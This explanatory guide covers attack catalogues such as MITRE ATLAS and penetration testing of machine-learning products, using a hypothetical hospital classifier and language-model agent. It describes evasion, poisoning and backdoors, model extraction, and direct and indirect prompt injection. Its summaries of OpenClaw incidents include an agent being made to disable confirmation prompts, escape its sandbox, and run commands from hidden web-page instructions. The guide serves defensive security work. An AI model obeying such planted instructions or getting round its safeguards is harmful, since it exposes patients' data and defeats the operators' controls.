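# Attack catalogues and penetration testing for machine-learning products

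## What attack catalogues and penetration tests are

An attack catalogue is a maintained, public list of known attacks on machine-learning systems, each with an identifier and a description. Security teams call each entry a technique, which is one way an attacker reaches a goal, such as copying a model or making it misread an image. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break a product's security within an agreed scope, and it ends in a report. Because time is limited and a machine-learning product has many places to attack, testers use a catalogue to find attacks that have worked elsewhere, then check which ones work on the product.

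Both practices come from ordinary software security. Machine-learning products are open to conventional attacks on the surrounding platform, and also to attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers those that depend on the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the platform to conventional security.

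### The parts of a product and the attacks on them

In a hypothetical hospital product, an image classifier flags chest scans that look abnormal, and a language model drafts a summary for the doctor from the scan result and the patient's record. The doctor can type a request to change the draft before signing it. The language model can also call a tool that searches the record system and another that sends messages to other clinics. The hospital runs the classifier on its own servers and rents the language model from a supplier over the internet.

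| Part | In the hospital product | One attack on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past chest scans, each with a radiologist's label | Someone with access to the archive relabels abnormal scans as normal |
| Model | The trained classifier | A contractor sends it thousands of scans and trains a copy on the answers |
| Inputs | New scans | An attacker alters an abnormal scan so that the classifier passes it as normal |
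| Outputs | Labels, confidence scores, draft summaries | An outsider uses the confidence scores to work out whose scans were in the training data |
| Retrieval | The step that fetches letters and notes for the summary | A referral letter carries hidden text telling the language model to leave out a finding |
| Tools | Record search and messaging | A clerk types instructions that make the language model open a record the clerk may not see |
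| Hosting | The hospital's servers and the supplier's interface | A thief logs in with a stolen password and replaces the model file |

Using the stolen password requires no knowledge of machine learning. The other six attacks exploit the models themselves, but several of them don't require that knowledge either. The clerk, for example, only has to type plain instructions. Each of the six has a standard name.

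The altered scan is an example of evasion, which means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In the textbook version, the attacker knows the model's parameters, calculates which small change to each pixel most increases the model's error, and produces an image that looks unchanged to a person. Real attackers often skip this calculation. NIST cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated with fairly simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, which a tester who tried only calculated changes would have missed.

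Relabelling the archive is poisoning, which means tampering with training data or a pre-trained component so that the resulting model misbehaves. The model may perform worse in general, or it may have a backdoor, which means it works normally until it meets a trigger such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. Poisoning requires some control over training, so NIST considers it difficult to carry out in the real world. The real incidents NIST describes all involve models that kept learning from whatever people sent them. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that their later mail would get through. If the hospital's classifier learns from newly labelled scans every few months, it is vulnerable in a similar way, but less exposed because the attacker has to reach the archive first.

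The contractor's copy is an example of model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. An attacker can usually settle for a copy that performs about as well as the original on the same task. Attackers often steal a model so that they can study the copy and work out evasion attacks to use on the original. NIST makes this point, and in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft had already drawn the same conclusion from its own experience.

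Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. It is possible because training reduces the model's error on the examples it learns from, so that error tends to be lower than on new examples. One of the simplest attacks, which NIST credits to Yeom and colleagues, uses the average error on the training examples as a threshold and guesses that any record with a lower error was a member. Membership can reveal private information, such as a patient's diagnosis when every scan in the training set came from a study of people with a rare disease.

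The last two names concern the language model. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, as the clerk does, and indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as with the referral letter. Both work because the developer's instruction to summarise the record and the text of the record reach the model through the same channel, and the model cannot reliably treat the first as a command and the second only as material to summarise. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands hidden in ordinary form input. The user is the attacker in direct injection but often the victim in indirect injection, like the doctor who, in the normal course of work, signs a summary with a missing finding.

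These names are not fully settled. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard to support the EU's AI Act. The draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), extends the definition of data poisoning to data that a system retrieves while in use. Under that definition the referral letter could count as poisoning, whereas NIST classes tampering with a retrieval database under indirect prompt injection. A team that mixes the two vocabularies may count one test twice, or skip it because each half of the team assumes the other is doing it. It is simplest to use "poisoning" for tampering with what goes into a model and "injection" for text that reaches the model in use.

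### What sets a penetration test apart

Suppliers offer several kinds of security check, and their names on invoices don't reliably describe what the testers did. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines a penetration test as a way of gaining assurance in a system by trying to breach some or all of its security with the tools an adversary might use. A vulnerability scan stops before any attempt to breach the system.

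| Activity | Scope | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Every machine and component the scanner can reach | A program looks for signs of known weaknesses | A list of possible weaknesses, some of them false |
| Robustness benchmark | Usually a model, on a fixed public set of attacks | A script runs the same attacks on every model | A score for comparing models |
| Penetration test | One product, within limits agreed with its owner | Testers exploit weaknesses and adapt as they go | A report of what they broke, how, and possible repairs |
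| Red teaming | A product or a whole organisation, with a goal to reach | Testers imitate an adversary and choose their own route | An account of whether and how they reached the goal |

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) explains that scanners match patterns, so they raise many false alarms and also miss many weaknesses. A penetration tester exploits a suspected weakness to prove that it exists and to show what an attacker would gain. This is also the riskiest part of an assessment, because it is the most likely to disturb the system under test. The report should then help the owner act on the result, and the UK government's description of the skill, *Penetration testing*, includes reporting options for mitigation.

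A benchmark has a narrower scope. AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that NIST lists, measures how vulnerable an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) is to malicious instructions in the data that its tools return. Its results can help a hospital choose between two language models, but they don't show whether instructions in a referral letter could make an agent send a patient's notes out through the hospital's own messaging tool, because the benchmark doesn't include that tool.

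Red teaming is broader and goal-driven, with testers imitating an adversary instead of working from a list of weaknesses. A red team told to get one patient's record out of the hospital might trick a clerk into giving up a password and never touch the language model. But people use the term loosely. NIST describes "automated model-based red teaming", in which one model writes attacks, a second receives them and a third judges the replies. Run on its own, that is closer to a scan or a benchmark than to a team pursuing a goal. The scope and methods in a "red team report" are therefore a better guide to what was done than its title.

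### Why machine learning changes the test

In a conventional penetration test, a good finding is repeatable. The tester writes down the steps, a developer follows them and sees the same failure, someone corrects the code, and the tester repeats the steps to confirm the repair. Almost every part of this process is less reliable with machine learning.

A language model's outputs vary between runs because it normally picks each word partly at random, so the same referral letter may divert one summary and not the next. Suppose the hidden instruction works 15% of the time (an invented figure) and that attempts are independent. A tester who tries it once has an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and after five tries the chance is still 0.85⁵, or about 44%. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a single success does not show how often the attack would work. The tester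 has to repeat the attack and report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that reach the attacker's goal. The classifier is easier to test in this respect because it normally gives the same score to the same file.

Repair is also harder. The weakness may lie in the learned parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. NIST points out that organisations may not be able to audit those numbers for weaknesses as they often can with open-source software. Researchers have also identified backdoors that survive fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training. Retraining on correctly labelled attack examples is one of the more promising ways to make a classifier harder to fool, but it can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is a serious drawback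 in a hospital.

Developers can often limit the harm. NIST suggests designing the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. For the hospital, the messaging tool could accept only a short list of addresses, and the record search could run with the permissions of whoever is logged in. Testers can check these changes as they would any other software change, but the language model remains as easy to mislead as before. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), another European standard, requires developers to have contingency plans for cases where they cannot provide an update. CEN-CENELEC likewise accept in their draft that nobody can fully eliminate the risks specific to AI.

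A test result can become outdated when the model changes or new attacks appear. Conventional software changes too, but its owner usually knows when. The supplier of the hospital's language model may replace it without anyone at the hospital changing a line of code, and each retraining of the classifier produces a model that nobody has yet attacked. NIST notes that an evaluation measures weaknesses at one moment, and that new attacks can change the assessment later. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again, but it does not define "major", so the hospital still has to decide whether to accept a supplier's description of an update as minor.

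Conventional testing is still necessary. Microsoft found that people who attack machine-learning systems combine the new techniques with old ones, such as phishing and moving from one compromised machine to the next. A team of only model specialists could easily miss the stolen password, just as a conventional team could miss the altered scan. ETSI advises using independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system, which for the hospital product probably means more than one person.

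### Where the catalogues came from

Conventional security had shared catalogues before machine learning did. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave when breaking into computer networks. ATT&CK dates from 2015, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. In a survey published in October 2020 by the University of California at Berkeley and the security company McAfee, more than 80% of companies used it.

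That same month Microsoft and MITRE released a counterpart for machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE named eleven other contributors, including IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus and the University of Toronto. The partners copied the layout of ATT&CK so that security analysts would not have to learn a new framework. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample is small and Microsoft sells security products, but the result helps explain why the partners wrote the matrix for working analysts.

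They also kept it selective, starting from attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against systems in real use. Some selection is unavoidable: NIST counted more than 11,000 research papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, and no test team can try everything in them. The matrix later became MITRE ATLAS, which now also covers language-model applications and agents. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, suggests it as an aid to threat modelling, having found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or turn them into a checkbox exercise. A catalogue does not prevent the checkbox exercise by itself, since a team can tick every entry without trying hard at any of them. Much depends on the work around it, which runs in a cycle and starts again when the product or the catalogue changes:

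1. Select a catalogue and the techniques in it that apply to the product.
2. Plan the test, including its limits and the result that will count as a pass.
3. Test by carrying out the attacks.
4. Measure how often each attack succeeds.
5. Repair the weaknesses, or limit the harm they can do.
6. Retest, with the old attacks and with new ones aimed at the repair.
7. Document the results and the risks that remain.

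## The main catalogues and how they are maintained

A security team first has to choose a catalogue, and no single public one holds everything it needs. MITRE ATLAS, which grew out of the threat matrix of 2020, describes how attackers behave. Other lists define terms, rank risks or record flaws in particular products. ATLAS is the best starting point for the hospital because it covers image classifiers as well as language models, and because MITRE publishes it as a data file that anyone can download and search.

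### What an ATLAS entry contains

In ATLAS, as in ATT&CK, each column is a tactic, something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system or stealing passwords. The column lists the techniques that serve that aim, some divided into sub-techniques. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics, of which 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers every way of reaching a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing its internals, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on.

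The entry for prompt injection uses nearly every field. In this table, the tactic, mitigations and case study come from a report by MITRE (2026) on an AI agent called OpenClaw, and the other values come from the July file.

| Field | Value for prompt injection | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051 | Lets plans and reports cite the technique exactly |
| Sub-techniques | Direct (.000), Indirect (.001), Triggered (.002) | Separate the routes by which the text arrives |
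| Tactic | Execution | Gives the attacker's aim |
| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Show which kinds of system are open to it |
| Maturity | Realized | Grades the evidence that the attack works |
| ATT&CK reference | None | Points to the same technique in conventional security |
| Mitigations | Generative AI Guardrails; Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data | Name kinds of defence |
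| Case study | AML.CS0051, a web page that took over an agent | Shows the technique inside a whole attack |
| Dates | Created 25 October 2023, modified 27 May 2026 | Help a reader trace changes |

The "Triggered" sub-technique is narrower than the other two. The attacker's text stays in the victim's systems until an event, such as an incoming email, causes an agent to process it.

Identifiers are safer to cite than names, because names change. In September 2025 MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation (*Updates*, 2025). A hospital with an older test report that gave only the old name would struggle to match it to today's catalogue. The numbering has gaps, so it doesn't show how many entries there are. The July file, for example, goes from AML.T0057 to AML.T0059.

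The platform field has four possible values: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI and enterprise (ordinary IT). All four apply to the hospital product, because its classifier is predictive, its summary writer is generative and has tools that make it agentic, and its servers are enterprise systems. Filtering by platform therefore rules out no entries for the product as a whole, but it helps divide the work between testers with different skills.

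Conventional testers will already know what to do when a technique has an ATT&CK reference. Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049), for example, refers to ATT&CK's T1190, and both concern weaknesses in programs that anyone on the internet can reach. Prompt injection has no such reference, so a conventional team would need to learn it separately.

The maturity field needs care when used to decide what to test first. MITRE added it to the data file in September 2025 with three grades. A technique is feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

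The grades don't always match these definitions. In the July file, MITRE grades deepfake-assisted phishing (AML.T0052.001), in which an attacker imitates a trusted person's face or voice, as only feasible. But the same entry cites real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE also grades extracting the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives to a language model, as feasible (AML.T0056) but discovering it as demonstrated (AML.T0069.002), although the two attacks are nearly the same.

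A hospital that tested only realized techniques would miss indirect prompt injection. MITRE grades prompt injection as a whole, and its direct form, as realized, but grades the indirect form as demonstrated. The hospital would therefore test attacks in which a clerk types instructions, but not those in which a referral letter contains hidden text. The letter is arguably more dangerous because the doctor has no reason to suspect it.

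The dates can also be misleading. Dozens of entries share the modification date of 27 May 2026, which suggests that the file's format changed rather than the attacks described. MITRE's update notes list the Triggered sub-technique among the additions of September 2025, but the data file gives its creation date as 4 November. Comparing the text of two releases is a better way to find changes than sorting by date.

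Mitigations are names for kinds of defence, and a developer has to work out what each would mean in a given product. For the hospital, restricting tool use on untrusted data might mean stopping the language model from sending messages while it works on a letter from outside. Some techniques have no mitigation. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE marks the defences for three techniques as still under investigation, including one in which the attacker makes an agent switch off its own security features.

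### How an attack gets into the catalogue

Many entries begin outside MITRE. In September 2025, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, says 14 of them came from a collaboration with MITRE. Zenity's researchers had already published an open-source list, the AI Agents Attack Matrix, and the two organisations adapted entries from it.

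One of the 14 is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker prompts an agent to send data out through a tool it is allowed to use, such as email. The hospital's messaging tool is open to this attack. A team using the previous edition of ATLAS would have had to file it under a broader heading such as LLM Plugin Compromise, and might easily have overlooked it. Zenity has a commercial interest in showing that agents are dangerous, but testers can check whether the attack works on their own product.

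A single case can also lead to a new technique. SesameOp (AML.CS0042) was a backdoor that attackers controlled through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface meant for building AI assistants. Their commands looked like normal traffic to a well-known service, so defenders watching for connections to suspicious servers could miss them. According to Zenity, which contributed to the case study, SesameOp inspired a new technique, AI Service API (AML.T0096), in the first ATLAS update of 2026. The technique generalises the attackers' method so that defenders can look for it elsewhere.

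MITRE's own staff work from incidents too, and the OpenClaw investigation is the best-documented example. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that makes decisions and carries out tasks on its user's systems without continuous supervision. MITRE analysed four attacks on it, dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026, and gave each a case study:

- AML.CS0048: a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read stored passwords and keys from a configuration file, and used the chat window to gain full control of the container in which the agent ran.
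- AML.CS0049: researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download from a shared registry. They also exploited flaws in an interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- AML.CS0050: a researcher built a link that took over the user's computer after one click. The attack changed OpenClaw's settings to turn off requests for confirmation, then broke out of the restricted environment.
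- AML.CS0051: researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put hidden instructions in a web page. The text imitated the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model, so the model ran a command tool without asking. The resulting script then planted instructions in future system prompts, through which the attacker could keep sending new commands.

In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE broke each attack into steps, matched the steps to ATLAS techniques and drew them as one graph to see which techniques the attacks had in common. Direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration came up repeatedly. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these techniques chokepoints because a defence against one could interrupt several attacks. MITRE also identified seven new techniques.

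MITRE published the report on 9 February, six days after the latest attack it covers, which is very fast for a reference work. Although the four cases are called incidents, security researchers found or demonstrated the weakness in all of them, and none of MITRE's summaries describes a criminal using it. The graph therefore shows how researchers attack OpenClaw, and criminals may attack it differently.

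People outside MITRE can send comments or case studies through the ATLAS website, report incidents to a separate sharing database, or join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group with corporate members. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 contributing organisations, mostly banks and technology or security companies, but also the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. The centre's AI security project, which began in 2024, helped produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

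Part of the checking is automatic. According to the documentation for MITRE's data, in a copy held by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the website compares each uploaded case study with a fixed template, and the project runs tests on its data. These checks can catch a missing field, but they can't establish whether an attack works or deserves its own entry. The editors have to judge both, and the inconsistent maturity grades suggest that they do not always apply the same standard.

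### Releases and growth

Until recently, MITRE updated ATLAS at irregular intervals. It lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months, with a seven-month gap in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. They also announced the first "Rapid Response Report", part of a faster process for analysing major incidents. They don't name the report, but the OpenClaw investigation fits the description, and MITRE presented it as the first of a series on agents.

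ATLAS releases are now named by date, such as 2026.05, instead of by version number, such as 5.4.0. The layout of the data file has also changed. A sample program in MITRE's documentation, as Ecosyste.ms copied it in April 2026, looks for techniques inside a list of matrices. The July file stores them elsewhere, so the program would fail on it. A hospital that loads ATLAS into its own software should check that the import still works before concluding that nothing new was added in a given month.

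Websites disagree about which version of ATLAS has 16 tactics and 84 techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives those totals for version 5.1.0 (November 2025) and says that version 5.4.0 (February 2026) added more. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* and AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* give the same totals for version 5.4.0, along with 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies.

The November version is almost certainly the right one. MITRE numbers its case studies from AML.CS0000, so a set of 42 should end at AML.CS0041. SesameOp, added in the first update of 2026, is AML.CS0042, and the OpenClaw cases of early February run to AML.CS0051. The first update of 2026 also added at least five techniques, so the total could have been 84 in both November and February only if MITRE had withdrawn as many as it added.

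| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The June 2021 figures come from MITRE's launch note (MITRE, 2021), and the September 2025 figures come from its update page. For the May 2026 release, AICSR, a third-party site, counted 16 tactics and 101 techniques in a copy of MITRE's data file, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives 57 case studies. EC-Council, a training company, reports 170 techniques but also 57 case studies, so it is probably describing the same release and counting about 69 sub-techniques as techniques.

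On these figures, the number of techniques more than tripled in five years, and about a third of today's total arrived in the eight months after September 2025. Some of the growth comes from adding ordinary techniques from conventional security, so it doesn't show that attackers invented new methods at the same pace. Impersonation, Masquerading and Cloud Service Discovery, for example, entered ATLAS in April 2025 with "enterprise" as their only platform and a reference to ATT&CK. The number of tactics is even less informative, because the set has changed. MITRE imported 14 of the original 16 from ATT&CK, and most of the tactics in the July file have creation dates after the launch.

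ATT&CK is still much larger than ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks. ATT&CK also changes less often, with two updates a year. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) points out that tools built on ATT&CK usually stay tied to the version that was current when they were built. Tools built on ATLAS face the same problem more often because ATLAS has monthly releases.

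The two catalogues can also become inconsistent. In April 2026, ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. The July ATLAS file still has a single Defense Evasion tactic. A hospital that reports conventional and machine-learning tests together would have to decide for itself which new tactic each ATLAS Defense Evasion technique belongs under.

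### Other lists and what each is for

ATLAS is one of several public resources that security teams use in this work. They differ mainly in what a single entry describes.

| Resource | What one entry describes | Who edits it | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A method that attackers use | MITRE, with outside contributors | Choosing attacks and reporting which ones the team tried |
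| NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2) | A class of attack, with the research on it | NIST staff and invited researchers | Defining terms and writing a threat model |
| OWASP's Top 10 lists | A major risk in language-model or agent applications | Volunteers | Briefing developers and setting a minimum |
| OWASP AI Exchange | A threat and the controls against it | Volunteers | Choosing defences |
| CVE | A flaw in a particular product | The product's supplier or another authorised body | Finding out which software needs an update |
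| AVID | A failure of a particular model or system | A non-profit organisation, from public reports | Looking up known failures of a model |

Suppose a tester has shown that hidden text in a referral letter can make the hospital's language model leave out a finding. In ATLAS this is AML.T0051.001, and from that entry the tester can find related techniques, such as hiding text by matching it to the background colour. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and reviews the published research on attacks and defences, so it is the better guide for working out what an attacker could do to the letter and what harm would follow. NIST publishes it in editions, so it can't keep up with events as ATLAS does.

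OWASP, a non-profit foundation, is known for its list of the ten most serious web application risks. Its volunteers have since written a similar list for language-model applications. In the 2025 edition, the letter falls under the first item, Prompt Injection. If the same letter made the model send a patient's notes to another clinic, the tester would also cite Excessive Agency, the item for systems that can do more than their task requires. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, includes Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse.

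The main strength of these lists is that ten items are few enough for every developer to read. They are too coarse for planning a full test, because a single item can cover dozens of attacks. Their order reflects the contributors' judgement rather than measured frequency. Neither list helps much with the image classifier, because its main weaknesses, such as altered scans, are outside the lists' scope.

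The OWASP AI Exchange covers predictive models and language models. It groups threats by whether they arise during development, through normal use of the model, or through ordinary weaknesses in the running system. For each threat, it describes controls in more detail than the short mitigation names in ATLAS. A tester might therefore choose an attack from ATLAS and use the Exchange to advise developers on how to address it.

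CVE is the standard numbering system for publicly known software flaws, and MITRE runs it with funding from the US government. Each record identifies a product, the affected versions and the nature of the flaw, so that an administrator can check whether an installed copy needs an update. The same event can appear in both CVE and ATLAS. MITRE gives a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253, for only one of the four attacks on OpenClaw, the one-click takeover. OpenClaw users can look up the unsafe versions in the CVE record, and testers can learn from the ATLAS case study how the steps fit together and might work against another agent.

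AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is intended to catalogue vulnerabilities in AI models as CVE does for software. It covers ethical and performance failures as well as security ones, and separates reports of single observations from the broader vulnerabilities they illustrate. A tester could report that a particular language model follows instructions hidden in letters, even if nobody has a fix. AVID relies on voluntary reports, so a model's absence from it is weak evidence that the model is sound.

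### What the catalogues leave out

A public catalogue can include only attacks that someone has disclosed. Victims often have good reasons to keep quiet, and criminals have no reason to publish. MITRE has responded by shortening the delay with monthly releases and rapid reports, and by giving organisations a place to share incidents. These measures help with attacks that somebody has noticed, but they can't produce an entry for a method that works only against the hospital's own combination of record search and messaging. Testers have to find such methods themselves.

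Contributors also influence what gets into a catalogue. Fourteen of the fifteen additions in September 2025 came from work with a single company that specialises in agents. The threats it described are real, but threats in a field without such a company, perhaps medical imaging, could take longer to be added. A catalogue may list few attacks on one kind of system because few people have looked for them.

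Entries also differ greatly in breadth. External Harms (AML.T0048) covers financial, reputational and other damage to an organisation, its users or the public, while the sub-technique Citations (AML.T0067.000) covers only the manipulation of references in a model's answer. The entry for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules, describes nine common prompting strategies, from role play to translation, as well as automated methods and direct changes to the model's parameters. A tester could therefore mark the entry as tested after trying only one role-play prompt.

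MITRE can divide a broad technique into sub-techniques, as it did with phishing when it added the deepfake entry in April 2026, but entries will always vary in breadth. A claim to have tested 80% of ATLAS therefore means little unless the testers describe what they did under each heading. MITRE's researchers have found a similar problem with ATT&CK. In a study of 144 attack-detection rules, summarised on the centre's blog, they concluded that matching rules to techniques does not measure the depth or quality of detection.

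A listing also doesn't show how often an attack happens. MITRE proposes maturity as a stand-in for real-world likelihood, but a single incident is enough to make a technique "realized", and further incidents don't change the grade. Maturity is still somewhat useful, because an attack that criminals have already used is a more pressing concern than one that has worked only in a laboratory. The number of case studies is no better a measure of likelihood, because researchers and companies choose which cases to write up. To estimate likelihood, the hospital would need other evidence, such as its own logs and reports from similar hospitals.

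A catalogue entry also describes an attack without supplying a test for it. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's centre has begun to write scripts that imitate attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, and plans to release the code. Such scripts would save time, but testers would still have to adapt them to the product, since a prompt written for a chatbot may not work inside a referral letter.

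CVE has a more basic difficulty with models, because its records work best when a flaw belongs to certain versions of a product and disappears in the next. The one-click attack on OpenClaw fits this pattern, since the fault lay in how the program handled links and settings. But many language models share the tendency to follow instructions in a letter, and there may be no version of a model without it.

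CVE rules allow records for hosted services as well as installed software. In 2025 Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract data through indirect prompt injection. The flaw could be given a record because it belonged to a named product and Microsoft could block the route by which the data left. The model's underlying weakness usually has no CVE number. If the hospital searches CVE for its language model and finds nothing, that does not mean the model is safe.

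## Planning a test from a catalogue

ATLAS has more than a hundred techniques, too many to try properly on every product, so planning a test mostly means choosing among them and recording the reasons. The planner lists the product's parts and connections, writes a threat model, uses it to filter the catalogue, fills in a coverage matrix, agrees on the limits of the test and picks the testers. A hospital that hires testers before taking the other steps is likely to get whatever tests they usually run.

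### Assets, connections and the threat model

ETSI requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets, including how the assets connect. Testers can often learn more from the connections than from the assets themselves. In the hospital product, the model that reads referral letters can also search records and send messages, so an outsider might be able to use a letter to get access to a patient's notes.

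The inventory should also list features that nobody uses. ETSI gives the example of a model that accepts several kinds of input in a system that needs only one. If the hospital's language model can read images, a scanned letter can also carry hidden instructions, even if the designers planned only for text.

The threat model is a written account of what the hospital wants to protect, from whom, and what the attacker knows and can do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team starts from the possible harm and works backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The team found that this produces more useful results than starting from a list of attacks. For the hospital, the worst harms might be a missed abnormality, a patient's notes leaking outside the hospital, and a clerk reading a record they aren't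 authorised to see.

The planner then asks who would want each of these. A patient might need a clean scan for a job or an insurance policy, and a thief might want records to sell. Some failures need no attacker, so Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users who cause them by accident. For example, a clinic's standard letter might say "please disregard our previous correspondence", which might lead the language model to drop an earlier finding from the summary.

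ETSI recommends that threat models address poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs). It also requires a new review of the threat model whenever someone adds or changes a setting.

### How much the testers should know

A tester's access doesn't have to match an attacker's knowledge. The hospital may give testers full access even when they stand in for an outsider who has none, because the testers have a few weeks and the outsider may have years. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access in this table. The last column, on likely cost, is this report's addition.

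| Access | What testers receive | What they can do with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Write attacks by hand, search by trial and error, try attacks developed on another model | Easy to arrange, but slow and heavy on queries |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | See how close each attempt came and adjust the next one | The model's owner has to expose the values |
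| Full ("white-box") | The parameters, and the means to run and retrain the model | Calculate attacks, study the model's internals, retrain it to bring out hidden behaviour | Risk that the model leaks |
| Documents ("outside-the-box") | Code, training data, design notes, earlier test results | Aim tests at known shortcuts, look for poisoned data | Staff time and confidentiality agreements |

A tester who can only query the model can miss weaknesses because they have little guidance on where to search. Suppose the model classifies scans with a million pixels each. A tester with full access can compute the gradient in a single calculation, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error. A tester with only queries could estimate the same numbers by changing one pixel at a time and recording the confidence score, but that would take about a million queries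 for one scan.

Better search methods greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 published query-only attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Even so, a query-only test that finds nothing may have ended too soon. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of these attacks succeed notably more often when the comparison accounts for computing time on the attacker's own machine.

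Queries will almost never reveal some weaknesses, such as a backdoor triggered by one particular mark, which a tester is very unlikely to hit on by chance. Queries also can't test the parts of a product separately. If a filter in front of the language model blocks a tester's letter, the tester doesn't learn how the model would have handled it, and an attacker may find wording that gets past the filter.

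Queries test how the system behaves in practice, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for any audit. An attack calculated on the classifier alone might fail in the product if other software compresses the scan first. The best approach is usually to find weaknesses with full access and then confirm them through the product's normal interface.

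The hospital can do this for the classifier, which runs on its own servers. If it worries about leaks, it can have the testers work on site, or give them an interface that runs their calculations without letting them copy the parameters. The supplier of the language model will probably allow queries only. Testers can partly make up for the limited access by calculating attacks on a freely available model and trying them on the rented one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way.

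The plan should list exactly what the testers receive, because the usual labels for access don't have fixed meanings. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that some researchers include the training data in "white-box" access and others exclude it.

### Which attackers are realistic

The title of that paper is also a claim about what to test. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident caused by calculated changes to an input. Their study of phishing pages, described earlier, also supports the argument, because most of the pages that left the detector uncertain were unlike anything in its training data.

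Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that researchers use the wrong measure of the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the top four teams to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A real attacker might well prefer the quicker method. Yet of the 88 papers on machine-learning security that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from leading conferences, only three gave any cost in money and none counted human effort.

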